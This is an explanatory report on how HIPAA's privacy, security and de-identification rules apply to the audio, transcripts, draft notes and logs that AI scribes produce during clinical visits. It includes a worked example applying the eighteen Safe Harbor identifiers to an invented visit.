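# HIPAA privacy obligations for AI transcription of clinical conversations

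## What AI transcription produces and when HIPAA protects it

An AI scribe is software that records a conversation between a clinician and a patient, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note. Hospitals also call this ambient documentation, because the microphone runs in the background. With older dictation software, the doctor spoke the finished note into a microphone, whereas an AI scribe records the visit itself, including whatever the patient says.

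The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) is the main health privacy law in the United States. Whether it protects a piece of information depends on who holds the information, what it concerns and whether someone could trace it to a person. HIPAA's definitions do not mention AI scribes, and applying them to one starts with identifying what the software produces during a visit and where each piece ends up.

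### One visit, from microphone to signature

*Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* (Duggan, Gervase and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at the University of Pennsylvania Health System in which 46 clinicians in 17 specialties used DAX Copilot, an AI scribe from Nuance, for five weeks. The clinician opened the patient's visit in the phone app of the hospital's electronic record system, confirmed that the patient and anyone else present agreed to be recorded, started recording, and stopped at the end of the visit. A draft of the full note, or of sections such as the history and the physical examination, was usually ready for the clinician to review in less than a minute.

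*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes the steps that commercial products share during that minute, though the details vary. The microphone in a phone, tablet or laptop picks up the clinician, the patient, anyone else in the room and the background noise. The device converts the strength of the signal into a number thousands of times a second. Some products save those numbers as a recording before passing them on, while others process the speech as it arrives. The device then sends some or all of the data elsewhere, typically to computers that the vendor (the company that supplies the scribe) runs or rents.

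Speech recognition software converts the sound into a transcript by calculating which words most probably produced it. More than one set of words may fit the sound, particularly when people interrupt each other, speak fast or use clinical terms. Other software separates the speakers by grouping stretches of speech that seem to come from the same person and labeling each group as clinician, patient or someone else. If a label is wrong, a doctor's question can appear in the note as something the patient reported, even if the words were transcribed correctly.

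The transcript and instructions about the note's format then go to a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. The model produces a draft note, which the clinician reads, corrects and signs. The clinician is responsible for the content of the signed note.

Most of these steps leave a record. Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care*, a US law firm's analysis, lists audio files, transcripts, summaries, draft notes and system logs among the records a single visit can generate. The usual pattern follows, although products and contracts differ on which records are kept and for how long.

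| Step | What it leaves behind | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Audio, either as a saved file or as a passing stream of data | The provider's device |
| Upload | A copy of the audio; logs and metadata | The vendor, with some logs at the provider |
| Speech recognition and separation of speakers | A transcript with speaker labels | The vendor, and sometimes the provider |
| Drafting | The draft note | The vendor, and the provider once the draft arrives |
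| Editing and signing | The signed note; logs of the editing | The provider |

Metadata here means details about a file, such as when a recording began, which clinician made it and which appointment it belongs to. Logs can be detailed. At Penn, an analytics tool in the record system tracked the share of note text that clinicians typed by hand each week, which averaged 11.2 per cent before the pilot and 7.9 per cent during it.

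Where a draft is stored depends on the product. Penn's scribe worked inside the hospital's record system. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) studied 17 family doctors around Toronto in late 2024. The doctors had used six products between them, all available as web applications, and five had no connection to the clinic's record system. A doctor using one of those five has to transfer the text to the record system, and a copy may remain in the web application. HIPAA does not apply in Ontario, but a US practice that buys a stand-alone scribe faces the same arrangement. Kuhn warns that recordings, transcripts, drafts and metadata may persist outside the clinical record and may later matter in litigation or a regulator's review.

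### Whom HIPAA binds

HIPAA does not protect health information wherever it happens to be. It binds certain organisations, and its protection extends as far as they do.

HIPAA directly binds three kinds of organisations, which it calls covered entities: health plans, health care clearinghouses (companies that convert billing data from one format to another) and health care providers who send health information electronically as part of a standard transaction, such as an insurance claim. *Are You a Covered Entity?*, a guide from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, gives doctors, clinics, psychologists, dentists, chiropractors, nursing homes and pharmacies as examples of providers. A dentist who files claims electronically is a covered entity, as is a large hospital system that does the same.

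HIPAA also applies to business associates, which are outside parties that create, receive, maintain or transmit protected health information on behalf of a covered entity. An AI scribe vendor will generally fit that description, as Foley & Lardner note, because it receives the audio and creates the transcript and the draft for the provider. Subcontractors that handle protected health information for the vendor are business associates too, such as a cloud company that stores the audio or a firm that runs the language model.

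HHS's *Who must comply with HIPAA privacy standards?* explains that the law gives the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which writes the HIPAA rules, no authority over types of private business other than these organisations. The limit is old. In commentary on the definition, reproduced in Bricker's *HIPAA Regulations*, HHS acknowledged that many other entities used identifiable health information but said that the statute gave it jurisdiction only over the listed ones.

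The duties come from three sets of rules:

- The Privacy Rule limits how covered entities and business associates may use and disclose protected health information, and gives patients rights over it.
- The Security Rule requires administrative, physical and technical safeguards for protected health information in electronic form.
- The Breach Notification Rule requires notice after a breach of unsecured information. The table of contents in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) shows separate sections for notice to individuals, to the media, to the Secretary of HHS and by business associates.

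The department's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) enforces all three. In May 2026, HHS reorganised the office and gave health privacy and cybersecurity their own division (HHS, 2026).

HHS published amendments to the Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026, and they take effect on 19 January 2027, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. Hughes (2026) reported in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* that the amended rule will give patients their records faster and sets terms for sharing records with apps. The existing Security Rule applies until HHS finalizes the overhaul it proposed in January 2025. *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), a post by the EHR Association, a trade group for electronic health record companies, puts the final version in July 2027 at the earliest.

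### The definition of protected health information

All three rules depend on what counts as protected health information (PHI). eCFR's *§ 160.103 Definitions* gives the definition in title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, as in force in July 2026. PHI is a kind of individually identifiable health information, which is itself a kind of health information.

Under HIPAA, health information can be "oral or recorded in any form or medium". When a patient describes chest pain to a doctor, the spoken words are already health information, so the privacy obligation exists before anyone records them. Recording them electronically also brings in the Security Rule, which covers only electronic PHI, meaning PHI stored in or sent by electronic media. That rule covers an audio file on a phone but not an unrecorded conversation. Even if a product processes speech as it arrives and saves no recording,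 the rule still covers the transcript or draft it stores electronically.

A health care provider, a health plan or another listed body must have created or received the information. The list for health information in general also includes schools, life insurers and public health authorities. The list for identifiable health information includes only providers, health plans, employers and clearinghouses. Anything a patient tells a clinician during a visit meets this condition, since the clinician receives it.

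The information must also relate to a person's past, present or future health or condition, to the provision of care to that person, or to payment for that care. A discussion of whether the patient can afford a drug, for example, concerns payment. A remark about a holiday relates to none of these on its own, but it is part of a recording that shows the speaker saw a particular doctor on a particular day.

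The identification element causes most of the difficulty. Information meets it if it identifies the person, or if there is "a reasonable basis to believe" that someone could use it to do so. HHS gives examples in its guidance on de-identification, the process of removing details from health data until it no longer identifies anyone. A name, address and telephone number in a public phone book are not PHI, because they include nothing about health. The same details become PHI when they appear with an indication that the person was treated at a certain clinic. A health plan's report that the average age of its members is 45 is not PHI, because nobody could identify a member from the average.

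The phone book example resolves most questions about logs. A vendor's log that shows a patient's name beside the time of a visit to an oncology clinic is PHI, even if it contains nothing the patient said. A monthly total of the hours of audio the vendor's servers processed is more like the average age of the plan's members, which is not PHI because it doesn't identify anyone.

The HHS guidance describes PHI as identifiable health information that a covered entity or its business associate holds or transmits. The limit on who holds the information comes from the scope of the law, not from the definition of PHI itself.

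Four kinds of record fall outside the definition even when everything else fits:

- education records under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, the federal law on student records
- certain treatment records of adult and college students, which the same law describes
- employment records that a covered entity holds in its role as employer
- information about a person who died more than 50 years ago

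The exclusions rarely help a clinic that uses an AI scribe, but they can put similar health records under different rules. If a hospital nurse hands in a doctor's letter to explain an absence, the letter in the personnel file is an employment record. If the nurse sees a doctor at that hospital as a patient, the recording of the visit is PHI. At a campus clinic that treats only students, the scribe's output may fall under the student records law instead of HIPAA.

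### Hard cases

A recording of a patient's visit is PHI in almost any realistic setting, even if nobody says the patient's name. At Penn, the clinician started each recording from the patient's visit page, which linked the audio to that patient regardless of what anyone said. A stand-alone web application may lack that link, but the patient may mention an employer, a street or the date of an operation, and the clinic knows who was in the room at that time.

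A recording without the patient's name can still count as identifiable health information. Under the regulation that HHS quotes in its guidance, a covered entity may treat health information as not identifiable only if a qualified expert determines and documents that the risk of identification is very small, or if someone removes eighteen listed kinds of identifier and the covered entity has no actual knowledge that the remainder could identify the patient. The list includes names and voice prints, and people disagree about whether an ordinary recording of speech contains a voice print.

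A similar problem arises when someone deletes the name from a transcript but leaves the appointment number. Anyone with access to the clinic's schedule can look up the number and find the patient. HHS lets a provider attach a code to de-identified records so that the provider can re-identify them later. The code must not derive from information about the patient, and nobody must be able to translate it into an identity by other means. The provider must not use or disclose the code for any other purpose or reveal how to reverse it. An ordinary appointment number fails because the clinic also uses it to run its schedule. A random code could pass if only the provider had the key and the rest of the transcript contained no identifiers.

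The vendor's position is more arguable. A vendor that holds a nameless transcript and an appointment number, but not the schedule that links the number to a patient, might say that it cannot identify anyone. The expert method leaves some room for this argument, because the expert considers what an anticipated recipient could do with reasonably available information. But the vendor needs the expert's documented finding to rely on it. Without that finding, the safer conclusion is that a transcript with an appointment number remains PHI in the vendor's hands. The HHS guidance also treats disclosure of a re-identification code as a disclosure of PHI.

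Patients sometimes record visits themselves. According to HHS guidance on personal phones and tablets, HIPAA generally does not protect health information on a patient's own device. The patient is not a covered entity, and the company behind a transcription app that the patient chose and downloaded is usually not one either. That company may therefore hold a full account of a consultation without any HIPAA duties. HIPAA may apply if the app came from the provider or its business associate. If the patient emails a copy to the clinic, that copy becomes PHI because the clinic has received health information about an identifiable patient. The version on the patient's phone generally remains unprotected.

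The guidance concerns phones that people use for their own purposes, so a clinician who records a visit on a personal phone cannot rely on it. That clinician is acting for the provider, and the definition of PHI does not depend on who owns the device.

Most professional advice agrees that HIPAA generally does not apply to a therapist who takes only cash. CAMFT's *Are You a Covered Entity*, written for California's marriage and family therapists, advises that a therapist who accepts only cash-paying patients, or who submits claims by post or fax, is not a covered entity. *The HIPAA Trap* (2025), a note from the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, reaches the same conclusion about providers who take no insurance and require patients to pay for themselves, though it calls this rule of thumb a slight oversimplification.

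The American Psychiatric Association is more cautious, telling psychiatrists that they are very likely covered unless they see only cash-paying patients, in person, schedule them by telephone, and keep paper records and write paper prescriptions. That goes further than the regulation in eCFR, which asks whether the provider sends health information electronically in connection with a listed transaction, such as a claim, payment advice, eligibility check or referral authorisation. Keeping records on a computer and sending audio to a vendor for transcription are not listed, so a cash-only therapist does not become a covered entity by starting to use an AI scribe. The association's caution still makes sense as practical advice, because a provider can easily become covered without noticing. CAMFT gives two examples: a therapist who puts a question to a health plan and gets the answer electronically,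 and one whose billing service files claims electronically on the therapist's behalf. Faxing a claim may also count, because the regulation exempts a fax only if the information did not exist in electronic form immediately before the transmission, which is doubtful for a claim faxed straight from a computer.

A therapist who bills even one patient's insurer electronically is a covered entity, so recordings of all that therapist's patients are PHI, including those of patients who pay cash. If HIPAA does not cover the therapist, it does not cover the vendor's handling of that therapist's recordings either, because a company can be a business associate only in relation to a covered entity. A vendor may therefore have HIPAA duties for one customer's audio but not for another's on the same servers. The HIPAA Journal's *HIPAA for Therapists* points out that state laws may still impose similar privacy,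 security and breach notification duties on therapists whom HIPAA does not cover.

Patients also talk about other people. A woman who tells her doctor that her mother had breast cancer has disclosed her mother's diagnosis, possibly without her mother's knowledge. HHS regards patients as free to give their doctors a complete family history. Once a covered provider has collected the history, HHS treats it as PHI about the patient, so the patient can see it, ask for corrections and authorise its release, but the relatives cannot. HHS added in a later answer that the history is "not about the family member(s)" and stays protected even when the relative died more than 50 years ago.

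The text of the regulation supports that reading. Health information includes genetic information, and genetic information about a patient includes disease in the patient's family members. "Family member" covers relatives up to the fourth degree, such as the children of first cousins, and treats relatives by marriage like relatives by blood. A husband's diabetes therefore counts as genetic information about his wife, even if they aren't related by blood.

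This arrangement is harder to apply to an AI scribe, because it captures more than a family history. A doctor taking notes by hand asks about inherited disease and writes down the answer, but a scribe also records the remark that a brother is drinking again. Ten of the 17 doctors whom Huang and colleagues interviewed described unintended material in their drafts, and their examples included casual remarks about family members. Kuhn cites a separate study that found personal information about third parties in generated notes, and observes that the patient's consent does not fully address the problem. The HHS answers probably settle whose information it is when the remark concerns a relative, but they do not cover friends or neighbours. On a literal reading, a provider who hears that a named neighbour has HIV has received health information that identifies the neighbour, who might then be the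 subject of PHI in the patient's record. That would affect who could exercise rights over the sentence, but not the provider's duty to protect the file, which is PHI about the patient in any event.

### The unsigned draft

A draft note is electronic PHI from the moment the language model produces it. It is created on the provider's behalf, concerns the health and care of a patient the system can identify, and is stored electronically. Some clinicians may think a draft has no legal significance until they sign it, but the definition of PHI does not require a signature, approval or entry into the medical record. Foley & Lardner include draft notes among the records that contain PHI, alongside the audio and the transcript.

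Accuracy doesn't affect whether HIPAA protects a draft either, and drafts are often inaccurate. Kuhn cites one study in which 70 per cent of draft notes contained at least one error, and another in which, averaged across products, 26.3 per cent of the key clinical elements were missing or wrong. If the software attributes a father's diabetes to the patient, the draft is wrong, but it still relates to the patient's health and identifies the patient. Leaking that draft could harm the patient more than leaking the corrected note.

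When clinicians sign a note, they vouch for its text. Signing may also affect whether a patient can obtain a given version, which depends on a separate definition. But old drafts left in a vendor's web application are also PHI, so a provider that protects only its signed notes leaves some of its PHI unprotected.

The audio and transcript can also contain more than the note does. Kuhn describes a simulated test of five products in which omissions made up roughly three-quarters of all errors, so the audio and transcript contained clinical details missing from the drafts. If a clinician deletes the remark about the brother's drinking from the draft, it won't appear in the signed note, but it remains in the transcript and audio for as long as the provider or vendor keeps them. HIPAA protects it there as well.

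## The eighteen identifiers in a recording, a transcript and a draft note

Under the Privacy Rule's Safe Harbor method, a provider can treat health information as de-identified only after all eighteen kinds of identifier listed in the rule have been removed. eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* gives the text in force in July 2026. HHS first published that section in December 2000 and last amended it in June 2013, years before clinics began using language models to draft notes.

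### What the list is for

The list of eighteen identifiers does not define PHI. A transcript can be PHI even if nobody in it gave a name, a date or a number. Telephone numbers are on the list, but a telephone number with no link to health or care is not PHI.

A provider does not have to remove any identifiers to treat a patient, and the signed note needs some of them, such as the patient's name and the date of the operation. The list of eighteen matters when someone wants to use a transcript free of the Privacy Rule's limits, for example to share it with outside researchers.

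Safe Harbor requires removing the identifiers of both the patient and the patient's "relatives, employers, or household members". The provider must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient.

HHS's main explanation of both conditions is OCR's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012). Under that guidance, Safe Harbor applies to free text as it does to labeled database fields, so a listed identifier must be removed wherever it appears if it is recognizable as an identifier. The guidance's examples of free text are discharge summaries, progress notes and interpretations of laboratory tests, so applying it to a recorded conversation takes some interpretation.

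### The list applied to a clinic visit

The letters in the table come from the regulation. The last column gives an estimate of how often each item comes up in speech and lists any differences in the draft or the logs.

| Item | In speech | In the transcript or draft | In file names, device data or logs | How common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Names | Greetings; relatives mentioned by name | Patient's name in the heading; relatives in the history | File named after the patient; appointment entry | Common |
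| B. Places smaller than a state | "We moved here from Dayton" | Home town or street in the social history | Location data attached to the recording | Common |
| C. Dates, except the year; ages over 89 | "It started on Labor Day"; "I'm 93" | Dates of onset, surgery, tests and follow-up | Start time of the recording; appointment date | Common |
| D. Telephone numbers | A number for calling back with results | A daughter's contact number | Number the patient dialed in from | Occasional |
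| E. Fax numbers | An employer's fax, for a sick-leave form | The same number in a letter | Fax log | Rare |
| F. Email addresses | Spelled aloud to set up an online account | Contact details | Invitation to a video visit | Rare |
| G. Social Security numbers | Last four digits, to confirm identity | Details copied from registration | Registration fields | Rare |
| H. Medical record numbers | Seldom spoken | Heading of the draft | File name, or the link to the chart | Rare in speech, common in drafts |
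| I. Health plan beneficiary numbers | Read from an insurance card | Referral letter | Billing fields | Rare |
| J. Account numbers | A question about a bill | Seldom | Patient's billing account | Rare |
| K. Certificate and license numbers | A truck driver's license, at a fitness examination | The examination form | Scan of an identity card | Rare |
| L. Vehicle identifiers, including license plates | An account of a crash | Accident history | Seldom | Rare |
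| M. Device identifiers and serial numbers | A pacemaker's serial number read aloud | Implant details | Patient's phone or home monitor | Occasional |
| N. Web addresses | A patient's fundraising page | A pasted link | Personal link to a video visit | Rare |
| O. Internet Protocol (IP) addresses | Almost never | Almost never | Connection log of a video visit | Rare in speech, common in video-visit logs |
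| P. Biometric identifiers, including finger and voice prints | Possibly the voice itself, which is in dispute | None in plain text | Speaker profile, if the product makes one | Depends on the dispute |
| Q. Full-face photographs and comparable images | None | Photograph in the chart heading | Video frames | Absent from audio, constant in video |
| R. Any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code | "I'm the mayor"; a trial number | An unusual job; a trial number | Appointment number; barcode value | Occasional in speech, common in logs |

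The best published guide to the personal details that come up in conversation is *DialogPII* (Roller, Czehmann and colleagues, 2026), which uses synthetic conversations. A language model wrote them, setting them in British cities and including 20 medical history interviews, and annotators marked the personal details. In those interviews, names made up about 22 per cent of the marked details, dates and times 17 per cent, family and other relationships 15 per cent, jobs 9 per cent and cities 6 per cent. Telephone numbers and other codes made up about 2 per cent each, and there were no email or web addresses. The categories are broader than the legal ones. For example, "Doctor" counts as a name when a patient addresses the doctor that way.

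Written notes contain a different mix of identifiers. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) used 100 real notes from the cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital. Annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in these notes, and 72.1 per cent were dates. A children's cancer service may record more dates than most clinics, but any note that lists tests, treatments and follow-up will contain many.

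Some visits contain few spoken identifiers. In *AegisVox*, Singh, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) ran software over 390 simulated or non-patient clinical conversations, and their main comparison covered 601 planned replacements of identifiers in 208 of them. This count includes only the identifiers the software found. Real visits may well contain more, because people playing patients have no real address or employer to mention.

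Small talk is likely to contain identifiers. *MedVidDeID* (Mopidevi, Jang and colleagues, 2025) includes a few lines from a simulated visit in which the patient's move to a new area comes up and someone greets a person by name. Those lines contain two places and a name, all within the first 75 seconds and before any clinical discussion.

Logs need a different check, because many of the numbers in them belong to the clinic. The list covers identifiers of the patient and the people around the patient, so it doesn't include the serial number of the clinic's tablet or the clinic's own IP address. In a video visit, however, the vendor's log may hold the patient's home IP address, which is item O. Video can also contain full-face images, which are item Q. Besides faces, Mopidevi and colleagues had trouble with tattoos, prosthetic devices, identity cards and computer screens in the picture.

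### Whose names count, and how much of them

HHS states that Safe Harbor does not require providers to remove the names of doctors, nurses or other staff, though they may do so. A provider must remove a clinician's name if the clinician is also the patient's relative, and a hospital's name if the hospital is the patient's employer.

The list does not cover the names of friends and neighbors unless they live with the patient. HHS applies the actual knowledge condition to these names, so the provider has to consider whether a particular name would identify the patient. The first name in "My friend Dave drove me" probably would not, but the full name of a friend who is well known locally might.

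The word "daughter" can stay under Safe Harbor because it is not a name. Software for removing identifiers often follows stricter or different rules. *SHIELD* (2026), a dataset of clinical notes for building such software, leaves words such as "sister" and "mother" unmarked. It marks the names of all health care workers, including interpreters and financial staff, along with hospitals, pharmacies, room numbers and pager numbers. *RedactOR* (2025), a system for the same task, picks out "wife" and "software engineer" in its sample record, although Safe Harbor does not require removing either. A clinic therefore learns little from a vendor's statement that its product removes "all PHI" until the vendor explains which categories it means.

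Under Safe Harbor, part of an identifier counts as the identifier. HHS gives a patient's initials and the last four digits of a Social Security number as examples that fail the standard. Both are easy to overlook in a clinic. Staff often ask for the last four digits to confirm who is on the line, and if the recording has already started, the audio contains item G. If a file is named with the patient's initials and the date of the visit, the file name itself contains items A and C.

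### Dates, ages and places

If a date is directly related to an individual, only the year may stay. HHS explains that "January 1, 2009" has to become "2009", and that the same applies to the date of a laboratory test. The date of a patient's appointment on 23 December must therefore be reduced to the year, but a receptionist's remark that the clinic closes on 24 December can stay.

People rarely speak in full dates, however. They say "last Tuesday", "over Thanksgiving" or "three weeks ago". The guidance rules out any information "more specific than the year of an event", which on a plain reading covers the weekday and the holiday. An interval such as "three weeks ago" is less clear. It reveals a date only to someone who knows the visit date, so it is fairly safe in a transcript that omits that date but unsafe in a file whose name includes it. The annotation rules in Roller and colleagues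 make a partly similar distinction, marking weekdays and seasons but not "yesterday" or "a couple days ago".

There is also disagreement over whether a year on its own counts as an identifier. When Singh and colleagues tested their detector on 219 invented questions that contained no identifiers, it marked something in 48 of them. Most of these false alarms were years such as 2018 or 2022, because the detector's instructions treated a year as a date and the test did not. The regulation does not count a year on its own as an identifier, with an exception for very old patients.

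That exception concerns ages over 89, which must become a single category, "90 or older". The rule also covers any date, including a year, that reveals such an age. In HHS's example, a patient born in 1910 receives care in 2010, and the record must give the year of birth as "on or before 1920" because the actual year would reveal that the patient is about 100. A patient who mentions finishing high school in 1953 is about 91 in 2026, so that year must be removed even if nobody states an age. The list also covers relatives, so a patient's remark that her mother is 94 needs the same treatment.

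A provider may keep the name of a state, such as Ohio, but must remove the names of smaller places, such as Cleveland. Population matters only for ZIP codes. A provider may keep the first three digits if the ZIP codes that start with them have more than 20,000 residents in total, and must otherwise replace those digits with 000. HHS lists 17 prefixes that failed this test based on 2000 census data, including 036, 059 and 102, but tells providers not to rely on the list once newer census data exist. Software with those 17 prefixes built in may therefore be out of date.

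A provider that needs full dates or towns for research can instead use a limited data set under the same section of the rule. The data set may keep dates, ages, towns, states and ZIP codes, but must leave out names, street addresses, telephone numbers, serial numbers, voice prints and most of the other listed items. It remains PHI, and the rule allows it only for research, public health or health care operations, and only after the recipient signs an agreement that includes a promise not to identify anyone (eCFR).

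### The catch-all item and actual knowledge

Item R covers "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code". The numbers include clinical trial record numbers, which HHS mentioned when it issued the rule in 2000. The codes include the barcodes that record systems attach to patients and their medications, because these are often unique to a patient or an event. HHS's example of a characteristic is a patient's occupation recorded as "current President of State University". Most occupations are not unique, so "teacher" can stay, but the name of the school must be removed because it identifies the employer.

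Palacios and colleagues read item R more broadly. They argue that it covers local shorthand such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital, the names of hospital buildings, internal clinic codes and staff pager numbers, and they say regulations require removing these. They reason that a specialist hospital, a rare diagnosis and a date of service can together identify a child even after every ordinary identifier has been removed. They cite research on Washington State discharge records that gave the hospital, diagnosis and attending physician but no names or addresses. News reports were enough to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records.

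The danger is real, but the legal claim goes further than the HHS guidance. A pager number identifies a member of staff, and HHS does not require anyone to remove even the staff member's name. Safe Harbor also reduces the date of service to its year, which makes the combination less identifying. The case for removing building names is stronger, because they may count as places smaller than a state. When an expert reviewed ten of the notes, the team added 227 identifiers that its trained annotators had missed, and classed 209 of them as geographic. A clinic that treats rare diseases has good reason to remove such details whether or not item R requires it.

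Actual knowledge is a separate condition, which a provider can fail after removing every listed item. HHS defines it as "clear and direct knowledge" that the remaining information could identify the patient, and gives four examples:

- The record gives the patient's occupation as former president of the state university. Combined with almost anything else, such as an age or a state, that identifies the person.
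- The researcher who will receive the data works for the provider and has a relative in it. The provider knows that the details, such as an unusual series of operations, would let the researcher recognize the case.
- The patient gave birth to an unusually large number of children at once, the press reported it, and the provider knew of the coverage.
- Someone has told the provider that the recipient has a table, an algorithm or another ready means of identifying the patients.

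Knowing that researchers have re-identified patients in other data does not by itself give a provider "actual knowledge" that its own data could identify someone. HHS does not expect a provider to assume that every recipient has the skills to re-identify patients.

The current president of a university is an example of item R, and the former president is an example of actual knowledge. The provider has to remove the detail either way, but item R depends on whether the detail is unique, while actual knowledge depends on what the provider has concluded about it. The actual knowledge test is hard to apply to an AI scribe, because a hospital may process thousands of transcripts that nobody reads and so may know little about what they contain. The clinician who was in the room knows a good deal. None of the four examples deals with a fact that one clinician heard and the staff preparing the data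 did not. A cautious hospital would ask its clinicians to flag unusual cases.

Whether a detail in free text must be removed can also depend on what a reader can recognize from it. HHS describes intake notes that contain only the words "Newark, NJ", with nothing to show whether this is the patient's home, a previous clinic or the site of a car accident. The provider may keep the phrase. But if a note says that the patient is executive vice president of the state university, the provider must remove that detail. The Newark example will seldom apply to transcripts, because people talk in sentences that supply the missing context. A patient who says "We drove over from Newark this morning, it's only ten minutes from the house" leaves little doubt about where they live.

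### Identifiers that nobody spoke

A draft note can contain identifiers even when the recording has none, and the most obvious source is the patient's chart. When a scribe works inside the hospital's record system, the draft may arrive under a heading with the patient's name, date of birth and medical record number. *RedactOR* includes an invented sample record with this structure, in which the note sits beside separate fields for a patient ID, a medical record number and an age. The text of the note adds an insurance number, an employer, a follow-up date and the name and telephone number of the patient's wife. Removing identifiers only from the note would leave the patient ID and medical record number in the fields beside it.

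Templates can also add identifiers to a draft note. One product that Huang and colleagues saw in use let doctors write their own note templates, and another could turn a visit into a specialist referral. A referral usually needs details that nobody mentions during the visit, such as the patient's date of birth and insurance number. A template made from an old note could carry over details about a different patient.

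Clinicians also add information to drafts after the visit, so a draft can contain details that are not in the recording. Several of the Toronto doctors gave their scribe spoken or written instructions once the patient had left, partly to include things they had not wanted to say aloud during the visit.

The language model can also introduce an identifier that neither the patient nor the doctor mentioned. If the doctor says "come back in two weeks" and the software has the date of the visit, the draft may give the follow-up as 18 December 2026, which is an identifier under item C.

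The software occasionally makes up details. One doctor told Huang and colleagues that when an unfamiliar detail appeared in a draft, it was about equally likely that the scribe had invented it or that the doctor had missed it. An invented name or date does not identify the patient, but a person preparing the text for release has to remove it anyway because they cannot tell it from a real one.

### Misheard names and numbers

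Speech recognition can change identifiers or introduce false ones, which makes later searches for them less reliable. To study this, Roller and colleagues had software read their written conversations aloud, then transcribed the audio with Whisper, a widely used speech recognition program. In a sample from a police interview, Whisper transcribed a hesitation as the name "Rhi". It wrote the Paris postcode 75002 as "75,002", which looks like a quantity, and a passport number partly in words, beginning "one nine fr one two three". A program that searches for long strings of digits would miss that passport number, although anyone reading the transcript would recognize it.

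HHS's guidance does not discuss transcription errors, so their treatment has to be worked out from the general rule. A slightly misspelled surname still points to the patient, so the safe course is to treat it as a name. A telephone number with one wrong digit is no longer the patient's, but it may belong to someone else, and a reviewer who has only the transcript cannot tell that it is wrong. If the software transcribes a town's name as two ordinary words, the name is missing from the transcript but can still be heard in the recording.

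The transcript is therefore an unreliable guide to what the recording contains. Mopidevi and colleagues used the transcript to decide which moments of the audio to cover with a tone. Their speech recognition software got 18.4 per cent of words wrong or left them out, and had trouble with phrases that contain numbers, such as "Vitamin B12". They warn that when the software misses a spoken identifier, nothing marks that moment of the audio for removal.

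Names can also recur, and missing one occurrence is enough to fail Safe Harbor. In one simulated consultation that Singh and colleagues processed, the name Doris occurs twice within a few words. The editing plan changed only the first Doris to Nina, and the edited audio contained both names.

### A worked exchange

The invented visit below takes place in Oregon on 4 December 2026, and the patient has come with her daughter. Bold marks the words that Safe Harbor requires someone to remove or change, or that the provider must consider under the actual knowledge condition.

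| Line | What people say | How the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dr Osei opens with "Good morning, **Mrs Halvorsen**, I'm Dr Osei." | The patient's name is item A. The doctor's name may stay. |
| 2 | The patient replies, "Call me **Ruth**. I turned **ninety-one** on **Sunday**." | A first name is item A. The age becomes "90 or older". "Sunday" gives away her birthday, so it falls under item C. |
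| 3 | "I'm her daughter, **Karen**," says the other woman. "She lives with me in **Tarn Hollow**." | A relative's name is item A and the town is item B. "Daughter" may stay. |
| 4 | Karen explains that her mother fell on the back steps on **the third of November**. | Item C. Only "2026" may stay. |
| 5 | Ruth says, "It's my left hip. I had the right one replaced in 2019." | Nothing to remove. A year may stay, and this one does not reveal an age over 89. |
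| 6 | "I still do the books at **Pell's Hardware**," she adds, "and I've missed a month." | The employer's name is item A. |
| 7 | Karen says that **Walt Dunn** from next door found her. | A neighbor is not on the list. The provider has to consider whether his name would point to Ruth. |
| 8 | Dr Osei remarks, "I saw the paper's story about **the oldest bookkeeper in the state**." | A unique characteristic, item R. The doctor also knows that the press has named her. |
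| 9 | Reading from the implant card, the doctor says, "Pacemaker serial number **PK 40718**." | Item M. |
| 10 | Karen asks the clinic to ring her cell, "the one ending **5512**", and Dr Osei says to come back in two weeks. | Part of a telephone number counts as item D. "Two weeks" may stay if nothing else shows the date of the visit. |

The draft note from this visit would be shorter than the transcript but might not contain fewer identifiers. It might leave out Walt Dunn and the newspaper, but it would probably open with Ruth's full name, date of birth (29 November 1935) and medical record number, none of which anyone said aloud. It might also give exact dates for the fall (11/3/2026) and the follow-up (12/18/2026). To de-identify the draft, someone would have to remove the name and record number, reduce both 2026 dates to the year, and give the year of birth as "on or before 1936".

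Suppose the software removes every listed name, place, date and number from the transcript but does not recognize line 8 as an identifier. The transcript still describes a woman aged 90 or older who fell in 2026 and is the oldest bookkeeper in Oregon. A short search of local news would probably turn up her name. Dr Osei has read the article, so the clinic would struggle to claim it did not know the transcript could identify her. The clinic has to remove line 8, and probably the bookkeeping in line 6, before relying on Safe Harbor for the transcript. The audio needs the same cuts, and it also contains Ruth's and Karen's voices, which may count as voice prints under item P.

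## Whether a patient's voice is itself an identifier

Item P on the Safe Harbor list is "biometric identifiers, including finger and voice prints". People disagree about whether an ordinary recording of someone talking contains a voice print. If it does, a clinic that cuts every name, date and place from the audio of a patient's visit has not de-identified it under Safe Harbor, because the voice print is still there.

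Whether a voice is itself an identifier matters when someone wants to treat audio as de-identified, for example to give researchers a collection of consultations. It also matters for a limited data set, which must leave out voice prints, so a provider that regards every recording as a voice print cannot include unaltered audio. The question makes little difference while the clinic keeps the recording with Ruth's chart, because that recording is PHI whatever item P means, and the clinic and its vendor have the same duty to protect it. Transcripts are unaffected because they contain no voice.

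### Recordings, speaker embeddings and voice prints

A voice recording stores sound. Someone who knows the patient may recognize them from it, but the file contains no measurements of what makes their voice different from other people's.

A speaker embedding is a list of numbers that software calculates from a recording to compare voices. In *Reidentification of Participants in Shared Clinical Data Sets* (2024), Wiepert, Malin and colleagues used a free program that turns each recording into 192 numbers. Two recordings of the same person should produce similar lists, even if the words differ. A second program scores how likely it is that two lists come from one person, and whoever runs it chooses the minimum score that counts as a match. Lowering that minimum finds more of the true matches but also produces more false ones.

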